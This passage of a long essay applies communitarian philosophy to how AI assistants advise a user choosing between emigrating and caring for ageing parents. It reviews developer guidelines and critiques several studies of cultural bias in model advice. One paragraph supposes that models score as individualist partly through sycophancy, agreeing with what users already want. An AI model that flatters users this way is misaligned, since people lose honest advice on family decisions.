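MacIntyre uses "tradition" to mean an argument carried on over generations about the goods that define a way of life. In *After Virtue* he contrasts this with Aristotle's belief that he had replaced his predecessors' partial truths with a complete account, so people could discard the earlier ones. MacIntyre thinks people can understand a present view only as a response to the past views it corrects, and that later thinkers may correct it in turn. The latest view isn't necessarily the best, because traditions can stagnate or decay. He rejects the conservative idea, associated with Edmund Burke, that tradition is a settled inheritance opposed to reason, and says that a tradition that becomes like that is dying or already dead.

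When the relatives say that the eldest must stay, they are therefore taking one side in an argument, and the eldest may ask for their reasons. The rule may date from a time when the eldest inherited the farm and looked after the old people in return. If the family no longer has a farm, one reason for the rule is gone, though the parents still need help. A company could survey the relatives' whole community and train an assistant on the results. The assistant might predict the community's preferences accurately without representing why its members once thought the rule was good or whether they still should. MacIntyre takes from Aristotle a distinction between what someone believes is good for them and what really is. A whole community can confuse the two, just as one person can.

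Crittenden thinks this leaves MacIntyre with two bad options. MacIntyre says that people can overcome the limits of their tradition "through criticism and invention". But in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) he also says that standards of reasoning belong to traditions. If so, either each tradition is right by its own standards, which is relativism, or people can criticise their tradition only from inside, which traps them there. Honneth (1995), in *The Limits of Liberalism*, similarly asks communitarians how they distinguish better ideas of the good from worse ones.

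MacIntyre replies that a tradition can fail by its own standards. Its members may run into problems they cannot solve, then find that a rival tradition can both solve the problems and explain why they got stuck. They then have good reason to change their minds, even without a neutral judge. This plausibly describes how some scientific theories replaced others. It is less helpful to someone who has two weeks to answer a job offer, since a tradition's members may take a century to discover that it has failed. It also gives people who see no crisis in their own tradition little reason to listen to outsiders.

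### Giving to people who cannot repay

MacIntyre later decided that people's dependence on others was an important omission from *After Virtue*. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), he complains that moral philosophers since Plato have mostly written as if people were always healthy and rational. When they do mention the sick and disabled, it is usually as objects of other people's kindness. But everyone depends on others in childhood, most people do so again in illness or old age, and anyone can have an accident. Moore thinks MacIntyre moved from letting culture determine which virtues people need, in *After Virtue*, to basing them on needs that all human beings share.

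MacIntyre describes people as belonging to "networks of giving and receiving". They learn to reason for themselves only because others looked after them first. In return they owe care to those who need it, even if those are not the people who cared for them. They may owe far more than they received, and they may get nothing back.

This helps explain a son's duty to a neglectful mother, which was a problem for the idea that his duty is repayment. On MacIntyre's account, his duty is to help people in need rather than to repay her in particular, so her failings do not cancel it. But this weakens the case that he owes his mother more than he owes the old man next door. It also doesn't follow that the eldest child must provide the care personally, because MacIntyre thinks families are too small to manage alone and depend on their local community. The eldest could reasonably ask the uncles who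 talk about duty to share the care.

A preference ranking represents the eldest as somebody with options and omits that they were once helpless and may be again. A reply that reminded them of this might be unwelcome, especially if they are healthy and hoping to hear that they are free to go. Raters might mark it down, perhaps rightly if it sounded preachy.

### Whether modern life can be repaired

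Cohen groups Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre as thinkers who hold that people are persons only because of their communities. But they disagree about what is wrong with today's communities.

Taylor thinks liberal societies have better ideals than their own theories suggest. A review in *The New York Review of Books* distinguished him from reactionary critics of modernity because he wants to show that modern people have more moral resources than they realise. In *The Ethics of Authenticity*, he attacks the shallow versions of "doing your own thing" to save the ideal behind them. He also thinks MacIntyre is too quick to believe that modern people live as their worst theories describe. For example, someone who says "it's just my preference" may still be ashamed of having left a friend in trouble.

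MacIntyre accepts much less of modernity than Taylor does. He began as a Marxist trying to explain what was wrong with Stalinism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he ended by rejecting Marxism along with every other form of "modern liberal individualism". He argues that liberalism appears neutral about how to live but in practice imposes its own view, in which people satisfy their preferences and settle their disputes by procedure. Rondel quotes his line that "the lawyers, not the philosophers, are the clergy of liberalism".

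Critics accused MacIntyre of nostalgia for ancient Athens and the Middle Ages. In a later preface, which Hyperlogos' *MacIntyre* reprints, he denied that the book contained any and said he wanted only to learn from some aspects of the past. He did not want a modern government to make its citizens virtuous. The ancient city might have done so, but he thought the modern state was the wrong kind of institution to be a moral community. It supplies services and occasionally asks people to die for it, which he compared to being asked to die for the telephone company. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that he hoped the small communities he favoured could hold out against the liberal order.

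Sandel is much closer to Taylor than to MacIntyre on this point. Both Sandel and Taylor think citizens of a modern democracy can share in governing themselves, which Taylor counts among the goods that people can have only together. The difference could affect how the eldest child sees a public home-care service. A follower of Taylor could see the carer's morning visits to the parents as something citizens have arranged for one another, and could feel that the eldest's taxes helped look after the parents. For a follower of MacIntyre, the carer may be excellent and the parents may need her badly, but the state that sends her is still a supplier, and the parents still need people from their own community.

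## Does an assistant that serves preferences assume a person without ties?

An economist might think that Sandel, Taylor and MacIntyre all overlooked the obvious fact that people have preferences about other people. The eldest child may want their parents to be safe as much as they want the job. An assistant that serves the eldest's preferences will then serve the parents as well, and its developer need not imagine a person without ties. If the assistant gives selfish advice to an unselfish user, it has misjudged what the user wants. The developer should fix that, but doesn't need a new theory of the self to do it.

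### A weight for the parents

To see how much this reply can account for, suppose that going abroad is worth 8 to the eldest and 2 to the parents, while staying is worth 3 to the eldest and 6 to the parents. The eldest counts each point of the parents' welfare as w points of their own, so w measures how much the eldest cares about the parents. Going scores 8 + 2w and staying scores 3 + 6w. Staying scores higher when 4w is greater than 5, or when w is above 1.25.

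| | Eldest | Parents | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go abroad | 8 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Stay | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

So staying can have the higher total, and the sum can include more of the family. Suppose a younger sister gets 2 if the eldest goes and 5 if the eldest stays. With w at 1, staying has the higher total if the eldest gives the sister a weight above one third.

Whoever sets up the sum has to make some decisions that have nothing to do with the eldest's feelings, such as whether the 2 and the 6 describe each of the two parents or the couple together. If the figures describe each parent, and the eldest cares about each parent as much as about themselves, then w is 2 and the eldest should stay. If the figures describe the couple, the same eldest might give the couple a weight of 1 and go.

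The result also depends heavily on what the eldest believes about the parents, who say that they will be fine. If the parents are right, going might leave them at 5 rather than 2, and staying would win only if w were above 5. The eldest can love their parents very much and still get this number wrong, and an assistant could learn all of the eldest's preferences without correcting the mistake.

### When the caring stops

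Suppose the eldest stays, with w at 2. After two years of hospital visits, the eldest is exhausted and w has fallen to 1. The parents need as much help as before, but leaving now scores higher, by 10 to 9. The calculation no longer includes any duty the eldest had.

Most people do not think obligations work like this. A nurse who has stopped caring about a patient still has to turn up for the shift, and the idea of a duty is most useful when people don't feel like doing it. Under this calculation, an eldest child would also have an odd way out of a hard decision, because ignoring calls from home until the worry stopped would strengthen the case for going.

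A better offer has a similar effect. If the employer raises the salary until going is worth 12 to the eldest, staying wins only when w is above 2.25. More money can be a good reason to go, because it might pay for a carer, but then it should raise the parents' number too, and here it raises only the eldest's.

The economist Amartya Sen described the underlying difference, between sympathy and commitment, in "Rational Fools" (1977). In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them helps you. In commitment, you act because you think something is wrong, even if ignoring it would leave you no worse off. The weight w represents sympathy fairly well but commitment badly.

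A defender of preferences can repair the sum by subtracting a penalty, k, for leaving when one ought to stay. With w at 1, any k above 1 makes staying the better option. A flexible enough sum can probably reproduce the verdicts of most moral views. But somebody has to set k, and if the eldest sets it by how guilty they would feel, it will fall as they tire, just as w did. If k stays the same after the guilt has gone, it represents a judgement about what the eldest owes rather than how they feel.

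The defender might answer that the eldest also has a more settled preference, which is to be someone who keeps their obligations even when tired. This answer works for many people, but not for someone who thinks the matter over calmly and finds that they don't care about their parents at all. A preference-based adviser has nothing left to appeal to with that person, whereas Taylor and MacIntyre would say that the person has missed something about their situation.

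The economist's reply therefore refutes the charge that serving preferences means serving selfishness, though Sandel never made that charge. His unencumbered self could nurse a father, but he objected to the idea that it could always give up that tie.

### Rawls and the Monopoly players

Rawls answered such criticism in a 1985 essay, "Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical". He said the original position was a device for finding fair terms among citizens who disagree about how to live. He argued that reasoning from behind the veil of ignorance no more commits people to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly makes them believe they are landlords. He needed only to claim that citizens keep the same legal rights even if their aims change completely, as Saul of Tarsus's did when he became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. Rawls also conceded that in their personal affairs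 people may have attachments they could not, and should not, stand apart from.

Sandel replied in a 1994 review of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, asking why people should put their identity as citizens ahead of their moral convictions when the two conflict. His example was the 1858 debates, in which Stephen Douglas argued that national politics should stay neutral on slavery because Americans disagreed about it. Abraham Lincoln answered that such neutrality made sense only to someone who did not think slavery a great wrong. Sandel concluded that people cannot decide whether to set a moral question aside without some view of the answer.

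Rawls's concession matters more for assistants than his argument does, because the eldest child is asking about their personal affairs, where Rawls agrees that some ties may be inseparable from the person. His defence of the veil therefore doesn't support an adviser that treats every tie as detachable. A company could still use his reasoning to set its own rules. Its users belong to many religions and none, so it may want rules they could all accept, which is a fair reason not to build in one community's view of filial duty. But a user who holds such a view can reasonably complain if the assistant talks to them as though they didn't.

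### Questioning one tie at a time

Will Kymlicka gave up more of the view that Sandel attacked. In "Liberalism and Communitarianism" (1988), he argued that liberals do not need to claim that the self exists before its aims, only that no aim is exempt from re-examination. The eldest cannot decide from outside all their attachments, but they can compare two lives that are both full of ties, one as the child who stayed and one as a researcher who phones home on Sundays.

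Kymlicka also denied that liberals value choice for its own sake. He thought people need the freedom to revise their aims because they may be wrong about what is worth doing. Taylor, who mocked the idea that choosing something makes it worthwhile, could accept this argument.

In his encyclopedia entry, Bell gives the communitarian answer that people may be unable to shed some ties. A psychoanalyst might think this about a person's attachment to their mother, and might expect trying to shed it to do harm. Questioning a tie may also change it. A man who reconsiders his marriage every weekend has a different marriage from one who does not, even if he always decides to stay. Kymlicka's position is stronger, because people who are free to question a tie need not keep questioning it.

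However, Kymlicka's principle applies to careers as much as to parents. Someone who asks an assistant whether they have to stay invites it to question the duty. They are less likely to ask it to question their ambition, which may also come from a family or profession they never chose. An assistant that examines only the tie the user complains about follows the user's lead, but Kymlicka's argument gives no reason to exempt the user's other ties.

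### Salem without witches

Allen Buchanan and Amy Gutmann defended individual rights by arguing that these rights benefit communities. In "Assessing the Communitarian Critique of Liberalism" (1989), Buchanan argued that rights to worship, speak and associate protect communities from the state, and that totalitarian governments have been a far greater danger to communities than liberal ones. Individual rights also have a practical advantage over rights held by a group, because any member can use them without waiting for the group's leaders to act.

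In "Communitarian Critics of Liberalism" (1985), Gutmann complained that communitarian critics want people to live in Salem without believing in witches. The Puritans of Salem had shared ends and settled roles, and in 1692 they hanged nineteen people for witchcraft. She thought communal values could supplement liberal rights but should not replace them.

Sandel had argued in "Morality and the Liberal Ideal" (1984) that intolerance flourishes most where people have lost their roots and traditions. He would probably answer Buchanan with another essay from that year, "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self", which says that power moved away from smaller communities as Americans came to rely on the national government to guarantee their rights. On this account, rights can protect a town but leave it little to decide. Taylor's argument about shared goods suggests another answer, since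 freedom of religion protects a congregation from the police but cannot stop its members from moving away one by one.

These answers don't remove the need for rights. Even if uprooted people are the most intolerant, someone in a settled community may need protection from it. Buchanan's argument also supports letting individuals consult an assistant in private. A member of a small sect can then ask about its teachings without permission from the majority or from the sect's elders.

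But rights leave most of the eldest child's question unanswered. The eldest already knew, when they asked for advice, that they have a right to emigrate and that no relative may stop them.

### From selves to policies

The legal philosopher David Luban doubts that a theory of the self can settle political questions. Two people may agree that relationships make us who we are, yet one may conclude that the state should shield families from change and the other that it should help people leave families that have damaged them.

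Taylor had granted much of this in his essay "Cross-Purposes" (1989), where he separated views about what people are from views about what policies to adopt, and found thinkers in every combination. The German liberal Wilhelm von Humboldt believed that people depend deeply on society but championed individual freedom. The psychologist B. F. Skinner saw people as separate units, yet favoured collective control. Taylor answers doubts like Luban's by arguing that a theory of the self still affects which policies people think of. For example, someone who regards a family as several individuals will not try to protect a good that exists only between them.

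Similarly, engineers' theories of the self don't determine what they build. A team that agrees with Sandel could still build an assistant that always recommends the job, and a team with no theory of the self could build one that asks how the parents are. The developer's instructions are a better guide to what a particular assistant is for.

### What developers ask for

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and its academic partners made an early attempt to answer that question in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They expected people to consult assistants about long-term plans and life goals, which could influence "who we want to be and to become". They defined an advanced assistant as an agent that plans and acts on a user's behalf, in line with that user's expectations, but argued that it must also respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society.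 In their view, fair deliberation across society should produce the principles for weighing these claims. These principles include laws and norms as well as ethical standards.

This account already went well beyond serving one person's preferences, but its three parties (users, developers and society) fit the eldest child's case awkwardly. The parents are neither users nor developers, and calling them "society" groups them with several million strangers. Gabriel and colleagues ask designers to keep non-users in mind, but Sandel was interested in claims like the one these particular parents have on their child.

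The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's rules for its models, was closer to what the communitarians criticised. OpenAI described the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers" and aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as was safe and feasible. To avoid paternalism, it made as many rules as possible into defaults that a user could override just by implying a different wish. It also gave quoted text no authority of its own. If the eldest pasted in a message from their mother that said "please stay", the assistant could treat it as information but did not have to obey it.

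OpenAI published a reorganised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. The new edition rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant social and professional norms.

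The parents are certainly among those affected. The relevant norms are harder to identify, because the relatives' norms may differ from those of the country where the job is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules remain defaults that users and developers can change. A user could presumably tell the model either to disregard what their community expects or to treat their duty as fixed and help them plan around it.

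In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length a passage from the new edition that comes close to Taylor's strong evaluation. OpenAI says a user might come to see that a harder choice "better serves their deeper commitments", and that the model can raise this when appropriate. But it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model should not treat its guess about what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

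The same warning applies to communitarians, who sometimes suggest that individualists have a deeper wish for community which they fail to notice. Cohen argues that if this wish did not come from the individualists' own community, communitarians are relying on a part of the self that is independent of its community, which is what they set out to deny. An assistant that told the eldest "deep down, you want to stay" would have the same problem and much less evidence for its claim.

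Mowshowitz is not very impressed by the changes. He finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the rules. A month later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and preserve individual agency. They wrote that the company looks at AI development through commercial, national and human lenses. There is no separate lens for families and congregations, though the human one may cover them.

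Anthropic relies more on judgement and less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to pay attention to users' immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy means a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview". Whether to take a job is within the eldest's purview, but the parents have a say in how they spend their old age, and the younger sister decides how to use her free time.

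On wellbeing, Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Their standard is "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a positive presence in someone's life. They say people often see flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and encouraging "genuine connection" as signs of care.

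This guidance appeals to tradition, but to everyone's traditions at once. MacIntyre would probably object that wisdom about family life comes from particular communities that have argued about it, and that they disagree. They may differ, for example, on whether "genuine connection" means a weekly phone call or three generations in one house. Still, an adviser that followed this guidance would not treat the eldest as a person without ties, and it would have a reason to ask about the parents for the eldest's own sake.

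The guidance also gives Claude a reason to care about the parents for their own sake, though they are not its principals. In a negotiation, Askell and colleagues want Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party "without representing their interests". This rule is sensible for selling a car but suits a family less well, because the eldest may be asking for help in order to do right by the parents.

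### What the assistant can hear

These documents make it hard to maintain that an assistant built on preferences must assume an unencumbered self, so the critique does not carry over as a claim about metaphysics. A ranking records that someone, whether a monk or a gambler, put one thing ahead of another, and it is compatible with any account of why. Rawls and Kymlicka showed that liberals do not need the unencumbered self either, and developers now write about commitments and connection in terms that Sandel might recognise.

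A criticism of defaults is stronger. When the eldest has not explained how they see their family, the assistant still has to choose whether to ask first what the eldest wants, what the parents need, or what the eldest has promised. It might treat exhaustion as a reason to leave or to find help. Critics of these defaults need no theory of the self. Cohen mentions a purely political communitarianism, such as the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's, which its supporters can defend with moral arguments about how people ought to live. Similarly, someone could argue that an assistant should ask about dependants before it discusses salaries because dependants have more to lose. Researchers can measure whether today's assistants lean towards personal choice, and a developer who dislikes the result can change the default.

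The critique is strongest as a claim about what information an assistant can get, because liberals have to accept that claim too. Kymlicka wants people to be free to revise their aims because they may be mistaken, and mistaken people need information from outside sources. In the worked example, accepting the parents' account moved the threshold for staying from 1.25 to 5. With a longer memory, the assistant would have more information about the eldest and might have a better value for w, but it would still have only the eldest's guess at the parents' number.

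An assistant can also miss the kind of reason a person has, since "I want to stay" and "I owe it to them to stay" produce the same ranking. Some researchers would replace preferences with the norms of a role. In a conversation, though, the eldest can say which they mean, or the assistant can simply ask, "Would you still think you should stay if you had stopped wanting to?" The answer won't show whether the parents can manage the stairs, but a user who says yes is describing an obligation, and one who says no may be relieved to find that out.

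## Do today's assistants favour personal choice over family and religion?

Several groups of researchers measured these defaults in 2025 and 2026, usually by giving models a written dilemma and scoring the reply. Three claims about the results are easily confused. The first is that assistants lean towards personal choice, the second is that they lean further that way than most people in the user's country do, and the third and strongest is that this makes the advice wrong for the person who asked. The first two can be true without the third, since an assistant might lean towards telling the eldest child to go, most people in the eldest's country might disagree, and going might still be right.

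Companies have released newer models since these studies, so the results describe the assistants of 2025 and early 2026.

### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata's April 2026 audit contains nine dilemmas besides the eldest child's, including a student who hates the degree their parents borrowed money for, a new wife whose husband wants her to stop working, an arranged match with no emotional connection, and a religious festival that clashes with a professional presentation. Jeripity Venkata put all ten to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. For nine of the countries, each model received each dilemma once in the local language, once in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and once in English with that sentence. For the United States, each model received only the plain English version. This produced 840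 answers, 810 for the nine countries and 30 for the United States.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting the group first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted an "anchor", a number from 1 to 5 meant to show how individualist people in that country are on the subject. The anchors come from the World Values Survey, whose interviewers ask samples of adults around the world the same questions. If an answer's average score was 4 and the anchor was 2.5, the gap was +1.5.

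The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Averaging the published scores and anchors by country gives these rounded figures:

| Country | Advice | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.9 | 2.1 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 4.0 | 2.8 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.7 | 2.5 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 3.2 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.0 | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.2 | 3.5 | +0.7 |
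| United States | 4.2 | 3.6 | +0.6 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 3.3 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.7 | 4.1 | −0.4 |

Jeripity Venkata writes that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, the two countries with the lowest anchors. This is true of Nigeria, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. The advice given to Indian users was the least individualist of any country's, scoring almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

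Japan is the only country with a negative gap. Jeripity Venkata argues this is because the models learned an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, and so treat Japanese users as more collectivist than they now are.

### The wrong survey questions

A gap is only as good as its anchor, and most of these anchors seem to come from the wrong questions. Jeripity Venkata gives an item number for each of five topics. Four of the numbers belong to something else in the survey's questionnaire:

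| Topic in the audit | Item | Subject of that item | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Q71 | Confidence in the government | Leaving the degree, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Women's roles | Q75 | Confidence in universities | Giving up a career after marriage |
| Divorce | Q45 | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
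| Obedience | Q31 | Whether men make better business executives | The eldest child, reporting a relative |
| Religion | Q6 | How important religion is in one's life | Seeing a therapist, the religious festival |

In the eldest child's case, the audit compares advice about ageing parents with opinions about male executives. A far better item from the same questionnaire is Q38, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. The questionnaire also includes items on divorce (Q185) and on teaching children obedience (Q17).

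The anchors suggest that Jeripity Venkata used the wrong data, and did not just copy down the wrong question numbers. On "divorce", Germany gets 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly more traditional than Indians. That is hard to believe about divorce, but it could easily be true of respect for authority. On "authority", China gets 1.00 and Mexico 5.00, which look like scores for trust in government. The survey's data files for Germany (World Values Survey, 2023) and the United States (World Values Survey, 2024) also label Q75 as confidence in universities and Q71 as confidence in the government. Jeripity Venkata did ask GPT-4o to match the dilemmas to topics, and it agreed in seven cases out of ten. But it was choosing among the same five topics, so this check could not reveal a mislabelled item.

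Seven of the fifty anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which according to Jeripity Venkata means that the country's average falls at the very end of the answer scale. If so, Japan's religion anchor of 5.00 would mean that everyone interviewed there called religion "not at all important". It seems more likely that the calculation stretched each item so that the most extreme countries landed on 1 and 5. An anchor would then show where a country stands relative to others, and subtracting it from a judge's score for a piece of advice would make little sense.

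India's figures are especially doubtful. Its Q75 anchor is 2.08 in the text, which is India's average across all five items, but 1.00 in the full table. The World Values Survey catalogue entry for version 5.0, the release that Jeripity Venkata cites, also does not list India among the countries covered.

Japan's anchor is 5.00, the maximum score, on four of the ten dilemmas, so the gap on those four can never be positive. Jeripity Venkata recalculated Japan's gap without the three marriage and gender dilemmas and found that it widened to −0.48, but the new figure still included two of the four dilemmas with a maximum anchor. Judging by the raw scores, Japanese users got about the same advice as Mexican and Chinese users. The models may well stereotype Japan, since adding "I am from Japan" to the Japanese prompts lowered the average score from 3.90 to 3.63, but the audit can't show that the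 stereotype is out of date.

Assistants may still be more individualist than most Nigerians or Russians. Someone would have to redo the comparison with the right questions to find out.

### What is left of the audit

The advice scores do not depend on the survey. They average between 3.7 and 4.2 in nine of the ten countries, on a scale where the judges were told that 3 is balanced. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives rough scores for some of the dilemmas. These are about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, but only about 3.2 for the religious festival and 3.1 for challenging a manager. So the advice leans strongly towards personal choice on marriage, but only slightly when a career competes with a religious event, which is the audit's closest test of personal choice against religion.

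DeepSeek-V3 also gave each answer a separate autonomy score. These averaged 4.64 for GPT-5.4, 4.62 for Claude and 4.37 for Gemini, and Jeripity Venkata calls them the strongest signal in the data. The family score averaged 2.77, which Jeripity Venkata takes to mean that the models steer users away from family duty. The score doesn't reliably support this, because the judges' instructions define 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist but never define the family scale. If DeepSeek took 5 to mean "very family-minded", the answers lean slightly away from family, but if it applied the only definition it had, they lean slightly towards it. A high autonomy score means much the same on either reading.

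The judges' instructions also named the user's country, so a judge could have scored identical advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. The design happens to allow a check on this, because Nigeria's local-language prompts were in English and were identical to the American ones when they didn't state the user's country. The answers to these prompts scored 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States, which suggests that naming the country to the judges made little difference here. When the prompts included "I am from Nigeria", the score fell to about 3.8. The models therefore did adjust their advice to the country, but nobody has shown whether they adjusted it by the right amount.

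A high score may reflect the models' agreement with the user as much as with individualism, because in most of the dilemmas the user already wants the individualist option and the family stands in the way. The student feels "suffocated", the wife does not want to give up her career, and the user with anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist and relatives who think therapy is shameful. No dilemma features someone who wants to do as the family asks while friends urge independence. Experiments on sycophancy can test more directly whether the models are agreeing with the user.

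A high score is also not always a fault. One user has discovered that a close relative is doing serious harm to people outside the family, which is roughly the position David Kaczynski was in. A judge might call advice to report the relative individualist because it breaks with the family, but the advice is hardly selfish.

### Ten answers to one question

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, gave 17 models a multiple-choice test without survey anchors. The test had 2,182 everyday questions on subjects such as work, education and family, each with ten short answers. Each answer was meant to reflect the values of one region of the world without naming it. The ten regions come from GLOBE, a large study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The models had to pick an answer and explain why.

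All 17 models picked the Nordic answer most often, on average 20.2% of the time, compared with about 10% if they had picked evenly among the regions. The Nordic share ranged from 16.1% for Cohere's command-r to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 23.9% on family questions, the highest of any subject. The models picked answers from Eastern Europe (5.6%) and from the Middle East and North Africa (5.8%) least often.

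This result resembles the audit's, but the details don't quite match. The models chose the Anglo answers, which stand for countries such as the United States and Britain, 11.3% of the time, barely more than chance and slightly less than the answers for sub-Saharan Africa (11.5%). When they explained their choices, they cited in-group collectivism, GLOBE's term for loyalty to one's family or close group, more often than any other value (38.2% of explanations).

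Rahman and Salam describe the Nordic answers as egalitarian and consensus-seeking, and suspect that models pass over answers that stress hierarchy. If so, the models may be biased against family authority more than against family itself. Most of the relatives in Jeripity Venkata's dilemmas give orders. An assistant might tell the eldest child to meet with the whole family and divide the care, and a judge might still mark the reply as individualist because it didn't tell the eldest to obey. Neither study tested this idea, but it would explain how models can mention loyalty so often and still score as individualist.

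The test's one large weakness is that OpenAI's o3 model wrote all ten answers to every question. The "Nordic" answer is therefore o3's one-sentence idea of what a Nordic person would say. Five reviewers and a lead reviewer checked that each answer would seem reasonable in its region, but Rahman and Salam do not report asking people in Sweden or Egypt which answer they would choose. If o3 wrote more practical advice when playing a Swede, the other models may have picked that answer because it was practical. Rahman and Salam rotated the order of the options carefully, so it mattered very little. They used only English and told the models nothing about the user, so their results describe the models' default choices and cannot show that those choices conflict with anyone's preferences.

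### Does the language change the advice?

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that both OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more group-minded answers in Chinese than in English. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles that overlapped more or less to show how close a person is to relatives or colleagues. When the researchers asked for help choosing an insurance slogan, GPT leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English.

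Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to repeat Lu and colleagues' work with eight models and many more test items. They found almost no overall effect of language. A few models were sensitive to it on particular tasks (GPT on two), but there was no consistent pattern. They conclude that Lu and colleagues had found quirks of two models and a handful of questions.

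This was not an exact repetition, because Sun and Wang say that the original test items were never released, so they wrote their own. They also made the models give reasons for each answer, which may have changed the answers. In one experiment, they told every model to respond as an average Chinese person, in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction moves a model's English answers towards the Chinese pattern, so Sun and Wang's instruction could have hidden the difference they were looking for. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, told them that their critique did not challenge the study's conclusions enough.

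Sun and Wang object more generally that a questionnaire about collectivism makes sense only for someone who belongs to a group. A model that agrees with "I respect decisions made by my group" has no group and is imitating people who have one. This is a good reason to be wary of talking about a model's "culture", but it matters less for advice, because a user who reads "put your family first" may act on it whether or not the model holds that value.

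Jeripity Venkata's figures are compatible with a small effect of language that varies by model. When the prompt already stated the country, switching from English to the local language lowered Claude's scores by 0.14, raised Gemini's by the same amount, and did not clearly change GPT-5.4's. Stating the country had a more consistent effect. Adding it to local-language prompts made the advice less individualist for seven of the nine countries, but slightly more individualist for Germany and Brazil.

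An experiment on mental health suggests the opposite. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, researchers described a friend with signs of depression to ChatGPT-4o and asked how likely it was to recommend a therapist. The average rating was 81.2 in English and 72.3 in Chinese. Whether the friend was a Chinese speaker in China or an English speaker in the United States made no significant difference. For now, the eldest child can't rely on writing in their parents' language, or mentioning where the parents live, to make an assistant take the parents more seriously.

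### Leaving religion out

Most tests of bias check for unwanted content, such as slurs or stereotypes. A model could pass all of them and still never suggest that a troubled user talk to a priest. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) calls this "omissive bias", a systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. The idea comes partly from television research by George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who argued in 1976 that when the media leave a group out, they in effect deny that it exists.

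Bias by omission is hard to judge because every answer leaves out nearly everything, and someone has to say which omissions matter. Wingate and colleagues used a survey of 1,125 American adults, who each read ten questions, such as how to practise forgiveness or how to save a marriage after an affair. For each question, they rated whether they would expect an answer to mention religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes").

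The researchers then put 150 questions to 27 models and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for religion in the answers. Even a passing mention earned full credit. The average score was 0.084 out of 1, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion. Across a larger pool of 343 questions, the correlation between what people expected and what the models did was 0.257, so people's expectations account for roughly 7% of the variation in how often the models mentioned religion.

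These numbers need several corrections, and most of them make the silence look less complete:

- Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions from the 343 because they showed the biggest mismatch between people and models. The 0.084 therefore describes the questions on which the models did worst. The correlation is better evidence, since it covers the whole pool.
- One sample answer, to a user who regrets their mistakes of the past year, ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The paper presents it as containing no religion. Under the scoring rules, a passing mention in a list should have counted, and it is unclear how many other answers the judge missed in this way.
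- The survey was about answers that might come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", not answers from an AI. It also measured what people expect, which may differ from what they want. The typical rating was around 3, or "Maybe", and the paper describes an average of 3 or more as expecting religion.
- Of the 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials. Jewish, Protestant and Catholic contributors supplied another 15, and the rest came from real conversations with ChatGPT. No Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation contributed.

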